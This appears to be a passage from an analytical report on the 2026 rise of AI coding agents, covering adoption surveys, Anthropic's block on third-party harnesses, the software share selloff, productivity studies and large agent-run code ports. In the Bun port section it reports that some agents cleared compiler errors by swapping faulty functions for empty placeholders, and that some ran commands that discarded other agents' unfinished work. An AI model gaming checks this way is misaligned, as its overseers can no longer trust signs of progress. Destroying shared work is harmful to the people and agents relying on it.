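|---|---|---|
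| GitHub Copilot | 76% | 29% |
| Cursor | 69% | 18% |
| Claude Code | 57% | 18% |
| Google Antigravity | not given | 6% |
| OpenAI Codex | 27% | 3% |

At the height of the excitement, Claude Code was level with Cursor and well behind Copilot. Its share had risen from about 3% in the spring of 2025 to 12% in September, so it was already growing quickly before Opus 4.5 came out.

The 3% figure understates OpenAI's position. In the JetBrains survey, 28% of developers used ChatGPT for coding, many more than used Codex. Olson noted that OpenAI had far more users overall than Anthropic, mostly consumers, while Anthropic concentrated on businesses. She cited a claim by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that Anthropic led among business users in mid-2025.

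### Codex, Antigravity and Microsoft

OpenAI released a Codex app for Macs on 2 February. OpenAI's *Introducing the Codex app* (2026) describes it as a command centre for several agents, each working on its own copy of the code so that they don't overwrite one another's changes. The app can also run tasks on a schedule and load skills for work other than programming. According to OpenAI, Codex usage had doubled since GPT-5.2-Codex came out in mid-December, and more than a million developers had used it in the past month. Willison (2026) called this a notable holiday spike. He considered Codex, like Claude Code, a general agent.

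Codex then grew faster. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) in early March that it had more than 1.6 million weekly users, over three times as many as before the release of GPT-5.3-Codex a month earlier. By June it had more than 5 million, over six times as many as when the app came out, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). These ratios imply that Codex had perhaps 500,000 to 800,000 weekly users at the start of February. Part of the early growth came from free trials, because OpenAI had made Codex temporarily available for free and doubled the limits for paying users.

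Google launched Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, before the surge, together with Antigravity, a programming environment in which agents can plan and carry out tasks across the code editor, the terminal and a web browser (Google, 2025). Gemini's consumer app already had more than 650 million monthly users, according to Constellation Research's *Google launches Gemini 3, Google Antigravity, generative UI features*. Antigravity's 6% in the January survey was twice the figure for Codex and a fast start for a two-month-old product. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Antigravity 2.0 takes ‘IDE’ out of its new IDE* describes a later version that puts the agents first and copies how the Claude and Codex apps start and track them.

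Microsoft was in an awkward position because it sells GitHub Copilot, which competes with Claude Code. Its CoreAI team, which makes AI tools for developers, had tested Claude Code for several months, and managers asked engineers on Windows, Teams and other products to install it. LeadDev's *Why Microsoft engineers are using Claude Code* (2026), which draws partly on reporting by The Verge, adds that Microsoft encouraged designers and project managers to make prototypes with it. A spokesperson said that companies regularly test competing products and that OpenAI remained Microsoft's main partner for advanced models. Such testing is normal, but asking whole divisions to install Claude Code suggests that Microsoft took the competition seriously.

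O'Laughlin and colleagues saw a deeper conflict at Microsoft, which rents computing power to OpenAI and Anthropic even though their agents may reduce the need for Microsoft Office and it needs the same chips for its own AI products. Microsoft told investors that its cloud business would have grown by more than 40% if that business had received all the new chips from two recent quarters. However, Microsoft had less to lose from Anthropic's success because it had invested in the company's February round.

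### Why Codex drew less attention

Codex was growing over the same holidays, and some prominent programmers preferred it. Peter Steinberger wrote that switching to it had roughly doubled his productivity, according to Fortune (2026). Claude Code probably drew more attention largely because it had more users. If six times as many developers used Claude Code as Codex at work, and both groups doubled, Claude Code would gain six times as many new users who could describe their experience. Twice as many developers had heard of Claude Code, so those accounts would also mean something to more readers.

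Codex did lead Claude Code on one measure, public pull requests, though this is a poor guide to how many people used each tool. According to Amplifying, Codex's cloud service opened about 82,000 a week in September 2025, while only 7,700 carried Claude Code's mark. By December, Claude Code's figure was still only 18,800. But the cloud version of Codex opens pull requests itself, while Claude Code usually works on the programmer's own computer, where it can do a lot without opening one.

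Timing helped Anthropic reach people who don't program. Stories about using Claude Code for tax returns and wedding photos drew their interest, and Cowork came out three weeks before the Codex app. Codex could do many of the same jobs, but in January most of OpenAI's customers still knew the company for its chatbot.

VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third-party harnesses* instead credits the breakout mainly to the Ralph Wiggum loop. That seems too narrow, since few of the best-known accounts, including those by Andrej Karpathy and Jaana Dogan, involved a loop. The loop does explain some of the excitement among heavy users, who soon quarreled with Anthropic over how they ran the model.

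### The block on other harnesses

In the second week of January, Anthropic blocked other companies' harnesses from using Claude subscriptions. The main target was OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. Users could log in to OpenCode with their Claude accounts, and it then sent Anthropic requests that appeared to come from Claude Code. For a flat monthly price, they could run Opus 4.5 in a harness they preferred. After the block, they had to use Claude Code or pay for each token through the API.

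Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team gave technical reasons, saying that other harnesses produced unusual traffic without the diagnostic data that Claude Code sends. This made it hard for Anthropic to investigate faults, which users blamed on the model. Anthropic's filters had also banned some accounts automatically. PiunikaWeb's *Anthropic reportedly blocking non-official Claude API connections* (2026) reports that by 10 January Anthropic had lifted all the bans it knew of.

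Many developers thought Anthropic's real reason for blocking other harnesses was money. One wrote on Hacker News that a month of Claude Code could easily use tokens worth more than $1,000 at API prices, while the largest subscription cost $200. Others compared the plan to an all-you-can-eat buffet that depends on people eating slowly. But a subscriber could also run a loop all night in Claude Code, so heavy use alone does not explain why Anthropic blocked only the other harnesses. Anthropic also benefited from keeping users inside its own product. David Heinemeier Hansson called the block "very customer hostile". Another developer thought Anthropic had been gentle, since it could have closed the accounts or charged API prices retroactively.

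OpenCode responded within hours by letting people log in with a ChatGPT subscription, and OpenAI cooperated. Dax Raad, who created OpenCode, accepted that Anthropic had the right to enforce its terms, but said the dispute hinted at an underlying problem, which was that "models aren't sticky" (quoted by Acidbath). Someone who likes a harness can keep it and change the model in a few minutes, so a company that owns both can keep its customers more easily.

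At about the same time, Elon Musk's AI company xAI lost its access to Claude through Cursor. VentureBeat's sources described this as a separate matter, which arose because Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic had cut off OpenAI for similar reasons in August 2025.

The dispute continued for months. *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown* reports that Google restricted subscribers who used its models through OpenClaw in mid-February, and that Anthropic explicitly added the ban to its consumer terms a few days later. In May, Anthropic allowed outside harnesses on its paid plans again, but gave subscribers a separate monthly credit for them, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). The separate credit limits the cost but doesn't address the missing diagnostic data, which suggests that the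 critics were at least partly right about the motive. The new terms annoyed users again, and OpenAI offered new business customers two free months of Codex.

### The fall in software shares

On Friday 30 January, Anthropic released plug-ins for Cowork that could automate tasks in law, sales, marketing and data analysis. Shares in several companies that sell software and information to those professions fell the following Tuesday. LegalZoom lost 19.7%, RELX 14% and Wolters Kluwer about 13%, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026). Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw legal database and Reuters, closed nearly 16% lower. A Bloomberg article republished by The Edge Singapore put the day's losses across software, finance and asset management at $285 billion.

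The pattern of that day's losses is the best evidence that the plug-ins caused them. Companies with large legal businesses were among the worst hit, and legal customers supplied roughly half of Thomson Reuters' revenue. Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business* says the plug-ins threatened the company's tools for automating legal work more than its archive of cases and statutes. Share prices also rose after Anthropic announced on 24 February that Cowork would connect to products such as LegalZoom and DocuSign, at an event where the chief executive of Thomson Reuters appeared. Thomson Reuters' shares gained 11% and RELX's 5.5%, according to the Law Gazette.

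But the plug-ins cannot explain the whole slump, because much of it happened before Anthropic released them. By 4 February the S&P 500 software and services index had fallen nearly 13% in six trading days and was 26% below its October peak, according to Reuters' *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (2026). The index must therefore have been about 15% below its peak when those six days began, which was also before the release. A widely held fund of software shares had lost 15% in January, its worst month since 2008. Shares in Salesforce, HubSpot and Atlassian had already fallen by 30% or more over the past year, according to an article reprinted by Low (2026).

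The software industry had problems that had little to do with Claude. Struta (2026), writing for S&P Global, noted that growth had never recovered from its decline after the pandemic, and that companies had paid staff with so many new shares that they diluted existing owners. Many software companies also charge per user, so they lose revenue when their customers lay people off. Paul Wick, an investor quoted in the article, saw no sign that corporations had replaced large software suppliers with programs they had vibe-coded.

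Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to the AI industry, called the idea that AI would replace software "the most illogical thing in the world". Mark Murphy, an analyst at JPMorgan, thought it illogical to conclude from one plug-in that AI would replace every important business program. Talley Leger, a market strategist, argued that better AI tools should make software cheaper to produce and so raise software companies' profits. His argument holds only if customers don't use the same tools to replace the software they buy.

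The plug-ins probably explain why legal and data companies fell so far that Tuesday, while a longer decline had left the whole sector vulnerable. January's excitement about Claude Code may have contributed to that month's losses, but its effect can't be separated from that of other worries using share prices alone. Investors were also reacting to what customers might do over several years. In McKinsey's survey a few months later, about a third of respondents said they had passed up a software purchase because of coding agents, which suggests that the fear had some basis. In February, though, Wick could fairly say that no such effect was visible yet.

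### After January

Opus 4.6 came out two days after the steep losses of 3 February, and Anthropic promoted it for spreadsheets, presentations and financial work as well as for code. Claude Code kept gaining users. In a survey from May to July, JetBrains (2026) found that about 39% of professional developers used it at work, up from 18% in January. In the United States, 47% did. Claude Code was now twice as widely used as Copilot, but JetBrains found that Codex was catching up rapidly.

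Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, a November Fortune article based on a securities filing, gives quarterly growth of about 47%, down from about 144% in the second quarter. Those rates imply revenue of roughly $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, so growth was fastest in the spring, after the excitement of January had passed. The company still made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power.

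No company's models kept a secure lead. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on Artificial Analysis's index in late October, when only selected users had access to it. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Artificial Analysis reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026) that Neon performed about as well as Fable 5.2 as a coding agent, at roughly half the cost per task.

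## What measurements say about productivity

Andrew Duca's fivefold gain and Malte Ubl's year of work in a week were estimates of their own speed. The best experiment from before the surge had found that experienced programmers could be wrong even about whether AI made them faster or slower.

### METR's trial in early 2025

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran that experiment for METR with AI tools from February to June 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the programmers had worked on them for an average of five years. Each listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing a bug, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each task. Most used Cursor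 with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour.

The programmers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Beforehand, they expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. On a task that takes two hours without AI, they would have taken about 2 hours 23 minutes with it but thought they had needed only 1 hour 36 minutes. Experts' predictions were even further off, with economists expecting savings of 39% and machine learning experts 38%.

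Screen recordings showed that with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the output. They accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated. They knew their projects very well, including unwritten rules that the AI didn't have.

Sixteen people is a small sample, and the confidence interval only just excludes zero. The trial also ended about five months before Opus 4.5 came out, so the 19% was not measured with the tools of January 2026. The gap between what programmers believed and what METR measured is more relevant, because nearly all the January claims were also beliefs rather than measurements. Becker and colleagues also noted that their results were compatible with large gains in unfamiliar code and on small new projects, such as most of the holiday projects.

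Earlier experiments had found that AI helped. *Vibe Coding*, a 2026 review of the evidence, traces the most repeated figure, 55% faster with Copilot, to an experiment in which GitHub's own researchers had 95 developers build a simple web server. In three field experiments with 4,867 developers, those with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). But the web server was an artificial exercise, and a count of completed tasks can rise if people split their work into smaller pieces. METR avoided both problems by using real tasks and having the programmers define them before the coin flip.

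### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second study in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results and warns that they are unreliable.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
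|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second study, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second study, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new intervals include zero, so the figures alone don't establish that AI saved time. METR still thought it likely that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that the study underestimated the gain. More developers now refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

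A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. A developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves one hour on each of eight tasks and nine hours on each of the other two. In total, it saves 26 of the 100 hours, or 26%. If the developer leaves those two tasks out of the experiment, the measured saving is only 10%.

METR (2026) listed other problems too. It had cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to give up AI. Some developers didn't finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard for them to say how long a task had taken.

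The refusals show that developers strongly preferred working with AI, but they don't prove that doing so had become much faster. People may refuse to work without a tool because it makes the work easier or more pleasant. In the first trial, some participants found working with AI less effortful even though it slowed them down, and many kept using Cursor.

The study also can't isolate the effect of Opus 4.5, because it started three months before that model came out.

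METR later tried a design that doesn't require anyone to give up AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, participants each had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program for fine-tuning, which means giving an existing AI model further training. METR randomly assigned them to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two models, so it can't show how much either one improves on working by hand.

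### Microsoft's rollout

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) provides the closest measurement of the surge. It tracked engineers at Microsoft, where use of coding agents took off in the first full week of January, until 29 April. The engineers used Claude Code or Copilot CLI, a similar terminal agent from GitHub. They had had Copilot in their code editors for years, so the study measures what terminal agents added to older AI tools.

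The researchers studied engineers who used either agent between 5 and 11 January. They estimated how many pull requests these engineers would have merged without it, based on engineers who never used either agent. The early users merged 24% more than the estimate (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%). The gain lasted well beyond the holiday excitement. It was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference small enough to be chance.

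Engineers who start using a new tool in its first week may differ from their colleagues, for example because they have a big project coming up. To check for this, Murphy-Hill and colleagues repeated the calculation as if the rollout had happened in October, and found no gain. This makes a lasting difference between the groups a less likely explanation, but doesn't rule out something that changed in January.

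They also compared each engineer's weeks with one another. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50% more in weeks when they used one on five or more days. These figures are harder to interpret, because an engineer who spends a week in meetings will use the agent less and merge less, even if the agent makes no difference.

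In the same kind of comparison, any use of Claude Code in a week was associated with 11% more pull requests, and any use of Copilot CLI with 25% more. Microsoft owns GitHub and employs all three researchers, which they disclose. Engineers also did not get the tools at random. Claude Code went first to particular divisions and individuals, so the difference may come from the kind of work those people did. Soon after the study period ended, Microsoft announced that it would withdraw Claude Code from most engineers and move them to Copilot CLI.

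Like commits, merged pull requests vary widely in size, so engineers who split their work into smaller pieces would seem more productive. The study didn't measure whether the code was harder to maintain. It found larger gains among junior engineers than among mid-level ones, and some engineers worried about how juniors would learn to recognise bad code. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) gives that worry some support. It found that coding agents improved productivity but harmed understanding, which a count of merged pull requests doesn't measure.

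### Pull requests on public projects

Researchers can study many more pull requests on GitHub, but they know much less about the people behind them. Several studies compare how often maintainers accept the work of different agents. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) argues that these comparisons mix the effects of the model, the tool and the user. Codex's low reversal rate, for example, may reflect more careful users or easier tasks.

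A high acceptance rate can also be misleading, because some projects merge agents' work with almost no review. Where maintainers do review it, they take on part of the work. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026) cites a study by Asdaque and colleagues that found that novices who vibe code create more review work for maintainers. If a beginner saves five hours and a maintainer spends three more on review, the project saves two hours at most, and maintainers' time is usually scarcer.

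*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* and METR's pilot can both be right, even though the newer model nearly doubled people's speed in the pilot. METR's participants had one task with a clear target and could spend all their time on it. In an ordinary job, a better model speeds up only some of the work.

### Why faster coding delivers less than it promises

Suppose a company needs 100 hours of work to deliver a new feature. Programmers spend 30 of those hours writing code. The other 70 go on deciding what to build, talking to colleagues, reviewing, testing and releasing it. If an agent makes the coding five times faster, it takes 6 hours instead of 30, and the whole job takes 76 hours. The total time has fallen by 24%. In general, if coding is a share c of the work and becomes s times faster, then

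new time ÷ old time = (1 − c) + c/s

With c = 0.3 and s = 5, this gives 0.70 + 0.06 = 0.76. In the time the company used to take to deliver 100 features, it can now deliver about 132. Even if the agent wrote code instantly, the job would still take 70 hours, and the company would deliver only about 143 features in that same time.

The saving shrinks further if faster coding creates work elsewhere. If 15 of the 70 hours were review, and reviewers now need twice as long because nobody on the team wrote the code, the job takes 91 hours and the company saves 9%.

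The gain at Microsoft is about the size this calculation would predict. Merging 24% more pull requests means spending about 19% less time on each. If coding was 30% of the work, it would have had to become almost three times as fast to save that much time. So an engineer could be right that coding now took a third of the time, while the company's output rose by a quarter.

Demirer and colleagues measured this loss at each stage of making software. They followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers from 2022 to 2026 and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, supervised agents such as Claude Code, and unattended agents.

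| What they counted | Output with all three kinds of tool, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Developers wrote 17 times as many lines of code but released only 30% more often. Files and commits increased much less than lines did, and releases increased much less than files and commits.

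Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines what comes from the stage before with people's own effort. How much of a gain gets through depends on how easily one can replace the other. They estimate the elasticity of substitution at 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for review and decisions. If output at one stage rises by a factor A and people's effort at the next stage stays the same, output there rises by a factor of

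(θ × A⁻³ + 1 − θ)^(−1/3)

The exponents follow from the 0.25. θ measures how strongly the next stage depends on the material it receives. If θ is one half, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%, because review capacity would already be limiting output.

Release counts probably understate the benefit somewhat. A project that releases monthly will still make twelve releases a year if each one contains twice as many improvements. The data also leave out most software that companies write for their own use. But adopters may start using a tool when they are about to work harder. Demirer and colleagues tried to allow for this by matching on earlier activity and running the same test on coding tools without AI.

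Companies can also reduce the 70 hours in the example by using AI for review and planning, or by dropping steps that made sense only when code was expensive. In the July interview with Willison, Cat Wu said that two years earlier a product manager might have spent six months agreeing on a detailed specification before anyone wrote code, and that going from an idea to a working feature now took perhaps a week. A named engineer still reviewed every critical change to Claude Code, but an automated reviewer alone checked many changes to less important parts. The team took more than six months to reach that point. It let the automated reviewer work alone on a group of files only once the reviewer was catching every problem that people caught.

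### Anthropic's own engineers

Anthropic should be among the companies best placed to remove such bottlenecks, and it has published the largest increases. Boris Cherny said in a May 2026 podcast that code output per engineer had risen by about 250% since the company introduced Claude Code, with no loss of quality or reliability, according to 虎嗅. He said that in his previous job at Meta, a large team might work for a year to raise productivity by 1% to 3%.

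Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a much higher figure than Cherny's. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024, and by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. Cherny's figure may differ because it comes from a different date. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, puts output per person at 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. A 250% rise would mean 3.5 times the old level, so Cherny may have meant 250% of the old level. Either way, his figure was probably out of date when he gave it.

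Both figures count code, and Demirer and colleagues found that lines of code exaggerate the gain more than any other measure they used. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true rise in productivity.

Kwa tried to work out what eight times the code would mean for a researcher's total output. In his simplest model, output rises by

U = M^β

Here M is the factor by which code increased, and β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, output rises by a factor of 2.8. If coding had been only 30% of the work, as in the feature example, output would rise by a factor of 1.9.

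This model gives a larger speedup than the 100-hour calculation. If coding is half of a fixed amount of work and becomes eight times faster, the person gets through only 1.8 times as much. Kwa assumes that researchers can partly make up for other shortages with extra code, for instance by running more experiments when they are short of good ideas. He argues that this must be possible to some extent. If every unit of research needed a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of thinking, and thinking did not speed up, researchers who spend half their time coding could use at most twice as much code.

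The estimate also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. In METR's first trial, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by a middle value of 1.8 leaves 4.4 times as much useful code. Using that lower figure in a version of the model where AI helps less with high-stakes code reduces the gain to about two times. Researchers may also be writing programs of little value, such as a tool to draw a diagram of a project's tasks, or coding more because they enjoy it. Kwa settled on a gain of about 2.5 times but noted that some of his colleagues at METR disagreed.

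Anthropic's staff gave a higher estimate. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated producing four times as much with the company's newest model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR found an average of about two times in its own survey of engineers and researchers, according to Kwa. Anthropic's staff had a stronger model, unusually good access to it, and an employer that sold it, which may help explain the difference. Given the results of the 2025 trial, neither survey can settle the question.

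METR also looked at whether Anthropic was improving its models faster, which is closer to a final product than a count of code. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) draws on internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's conclusion that models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025, when Opus 4.5 came out.

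### The fivefold and fiftyfold claims

Mert Demirer said in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* that developers report doing in minutes what used to take them a whole day. He did not treat this as contradicting his finding that releases rose by 30%. The reports are about individual tasks, while his study counts what developers eventually released.

By the 100-hour calculation, a fivefold overall gain requires the agent to speed up at least 80% of the work, even if it does that part instantly. A fiftyfold gain, roughly equivalent to finishing a year's project in a week of calendar time, requires it to speed up at least 98%.

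Ubl's holiday project could have met that condition. Someone building a new program alone doesn't wait for a colleague's approval or hold meetings about the design, so nearly all the work is building. In a job where coding takes 30% of the time, the same person with the same agent could gain no more than 43% unless the rest of the job changed too. Duca's claim is harder to accept, because it covered all his work. It could be true if he also used Claude Code for testing, planning and support, or if he did much more coding than most chief executives. None of the studies of ordinary company work described here found a fivefold rise in finished output.

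Large gains can also be real when the work would not otherwise have been done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its previous level. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic says it would not have happened without Claude, so the fixes did not save the company four years of salary. David Holz's Christmas projects were probably similar, since he would presumably not have done most of them without AI.

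## Coding agents later in 2026 and the forecasts of January

Most of the productivity data end in spring 2026, but some of January's boldest forecasts were about the end of the year. In one of them, made in Davos, Dario Amodei said "we might be six to 12 months away" from a model doing "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do "end to end", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. He prefaced this with "I don't know". The twelve months end in late January 2027, so several weeks remained as of early December.

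Amodei was defending a larger prediction, that by 2026 or 2027 a model would match Nobel laureates in many fields. He expected models that were good at coding and AI research to speed up work on the next models. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was more cautious. He said coding and mathematics were easier to automate because people can verify the output, while checking a result in chemistry may require an experiment. He thought coming up with the right question was much harder.

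The press made the forecast sound stronger than it was. Small (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says AI Could Replace Software Engineers*, wrote that Amodei believed software engineers "may soon be an extinct species". Amodei had talked about the work engineers do, not how many engineers companies would employ.

### What would count

"Most" could mean most of the code or most of the job. In the earlier example of a feature that takes 100 hours, coding took 30, so a model that wrote every line would still do less than a third of the work. To do most of it, the model would also have to take over more than 20 of the 70 hours of planning, review, testing and release. "End to end" also means the model would get from the request to a working release without an engineer stepping in.

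By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, which meets the standard if only code counts. But this leaves out much of what engineers do. In Davos, Amodei said some of his engineers no longer wrote code but still edited what the model wrote and did "the things around it".

Agents were working for longer between instructions. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues analysed a sample of GitHub Copilot use from June 2026, covering 3.2 million users and 13 million sessions. The sessions contained 761 million calls to a model, or about 59 each, while users gave instructions only occasionally. These counts don't show how often the agents' work was good enough to use.

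### The port of Bun

The strongest evidence for Amodei's forecast came from Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Claude Code runs on Bun, and Anthropic bought the company behind it in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, by Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), describes how agents translated 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust between 3 and 14 May. Sumner published the account in July.

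Sumner wanted to get rid of a recurring type of bug. In Zig, programmers must specify when to release each piece of memory. If they forget, the program slowly uses up memory, and if they release a piece too early, it may crash. Rust's compiler, which turns code into something a computer can run, rejects many of these mistakes.

Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the rules into a guide. Other agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. He then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for faults, and a fourth fixed them. The reviewers saw only the changed code and were told to assume it was wrong.

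The full run went wrong within two minutes. The agents shared copies of the project, and some ran commands that hid or discarded the others' unfinished work. Sumner banned those commands and split the job among four copies of the project, with 16 agents on each. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines of code a minute, but none of it worked yet.

The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents used as a to-do list. Some agents got rid of errors by replacing faulty functions with empty placeholders. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. After the program compiled, the agents repaired it until it passed Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

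The tokens would have cost about $165,000 at API prices. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. That estimate looks low compared with a migration described in The Pragmatic Engineer's *We need to talk about migrations with AI*. The software company Sentry took a year and a half to convert 95,000 lines from JavaScript to TypeScript, with around ten engineers involved and a cost of $2 million to $4 million.

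The port passed the tests, but Sumner lists 19 known regressions, meaning things that worked before the port and failed after it. All have since been fixed. Several came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Zig always runs the code inside a certain kind of check, but Rust removes the similar check from the finished program. One of these checks contained a step that the program needed, so a feature worked in testing and broke for users. An agent had also left in a temporary value that cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects hit the limit.

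The new version also fixed 128 bugs. After building the same project 2,000 times in a test, the old version was using 6.7 gigabytes of memory and the new one 0.6. Claude Code switched to the Rust version on 17 June. Willison (2026) searched his own copy of Claude Code in July and found convincing signs of the switch. Sumner works for Anthropic and had early access to the model he used, Claude Fable 5, but users could check that the program worked.

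The agents did nearly all the coding, reviewing and debugging. Sumner decided that Bun needed the port, chose to translate everything at once, watched the agents for most of the 11 days, and changed their instructions when they went wrong. Willison (2026) called the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering", which praises Sumner as much as the model. The project comes close to Amodei's forecast for one large task, but an engineer still ran it.

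### GitHub's rewrite and a product built from nothing

GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent, replacing TypeScript with more than 800,000 lines of Rust. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes the project, which Toub led. GitHub replaced the program in stages while continuing to release new versions. By late August, Copilot's command-line tool ran on the Rust code, though its terminal interface was still in TypeScript (GitHub, 2026).

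GitHub advertised the rewrite as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". In *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, Jovanović (2026) says this is true in a narrow sense, because Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and built the parts that connect it to other programs. The tokens cost about $120,000. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 pull requests, which averaged more than 6,000 lines each if they contained all the new code. Jovanović notes that no human read all of that code.

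Two other projects help show what was typical. In February, Willison (2026) quoted a programmer who had used Claude Code and Codex to port parts of a JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. The programmer made the decisions and gave the agents hundreds of small prompts. The same month, OpenAI's post *Harness Engineering* described a new product that contained no hand-written code. The post is unrelated to the study of eleven agents with the same title.

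| Project | Starting point | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of a JavaScript engine | C++ code | 25,000 lines of Rust | 2 weeks |
| Bun | Zig code | 535,000 lines of Zig | 11 days |
| Copilot's agent software | TypeScript code | Over 800,000 lines of Rust | 14.5 weeks |
| OpenAI's product | Empty project | About 1 million lines | 5 months |

Agents translated about 27 times as many lines per day for Bun as in the February project. The newer model probably explains some of the difference, but Sumner also ran far more agents and gave them much less guidance.

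OpenAI's product is the best evidence that agents could do more than translate. Three engineers started it in August 2025 with GPT-5, and the team later grew to seven. They estimated that building it took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. But the model didn't do the whole job here either, because the team spent months specifying what they wanted and building ways for the agents to check their work.

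### Why a port is easier than a new design

An agent porting a program can settle most design questions by checking the old code. If the online shop from the first example moved its software to a new language, the agent could look up whether the discount applies to orders in a foreign currency. For a new shop, someone would have to decide, and the answer would depend on the business.

The old program also makes the work easy to check. The programmer in February required the old and new versions to produce identical output, down to the last byte. Bun's tests were in TypeScript, so Sumner could run them unchanged on either version. A new program has no such tests at first, and if the agent writes them itself, it may build the same misunderstanding into both the tests and the code.

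Ports are also easy to divide among agents. Sumner could assign files and errors to 64 agents because the overall structure already existed. In a new program, work on many pieces can't start until someone has decided how they fit together.

In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely Orosz thought others could repeat Sumner's success if they had a motivated engineer who knew the code very well, an extremely robust test suite, and money for tokens. He quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who called $165,000 "an incredible deal" but found that Fable did best on "hard, focused tasks with clear reward functions".

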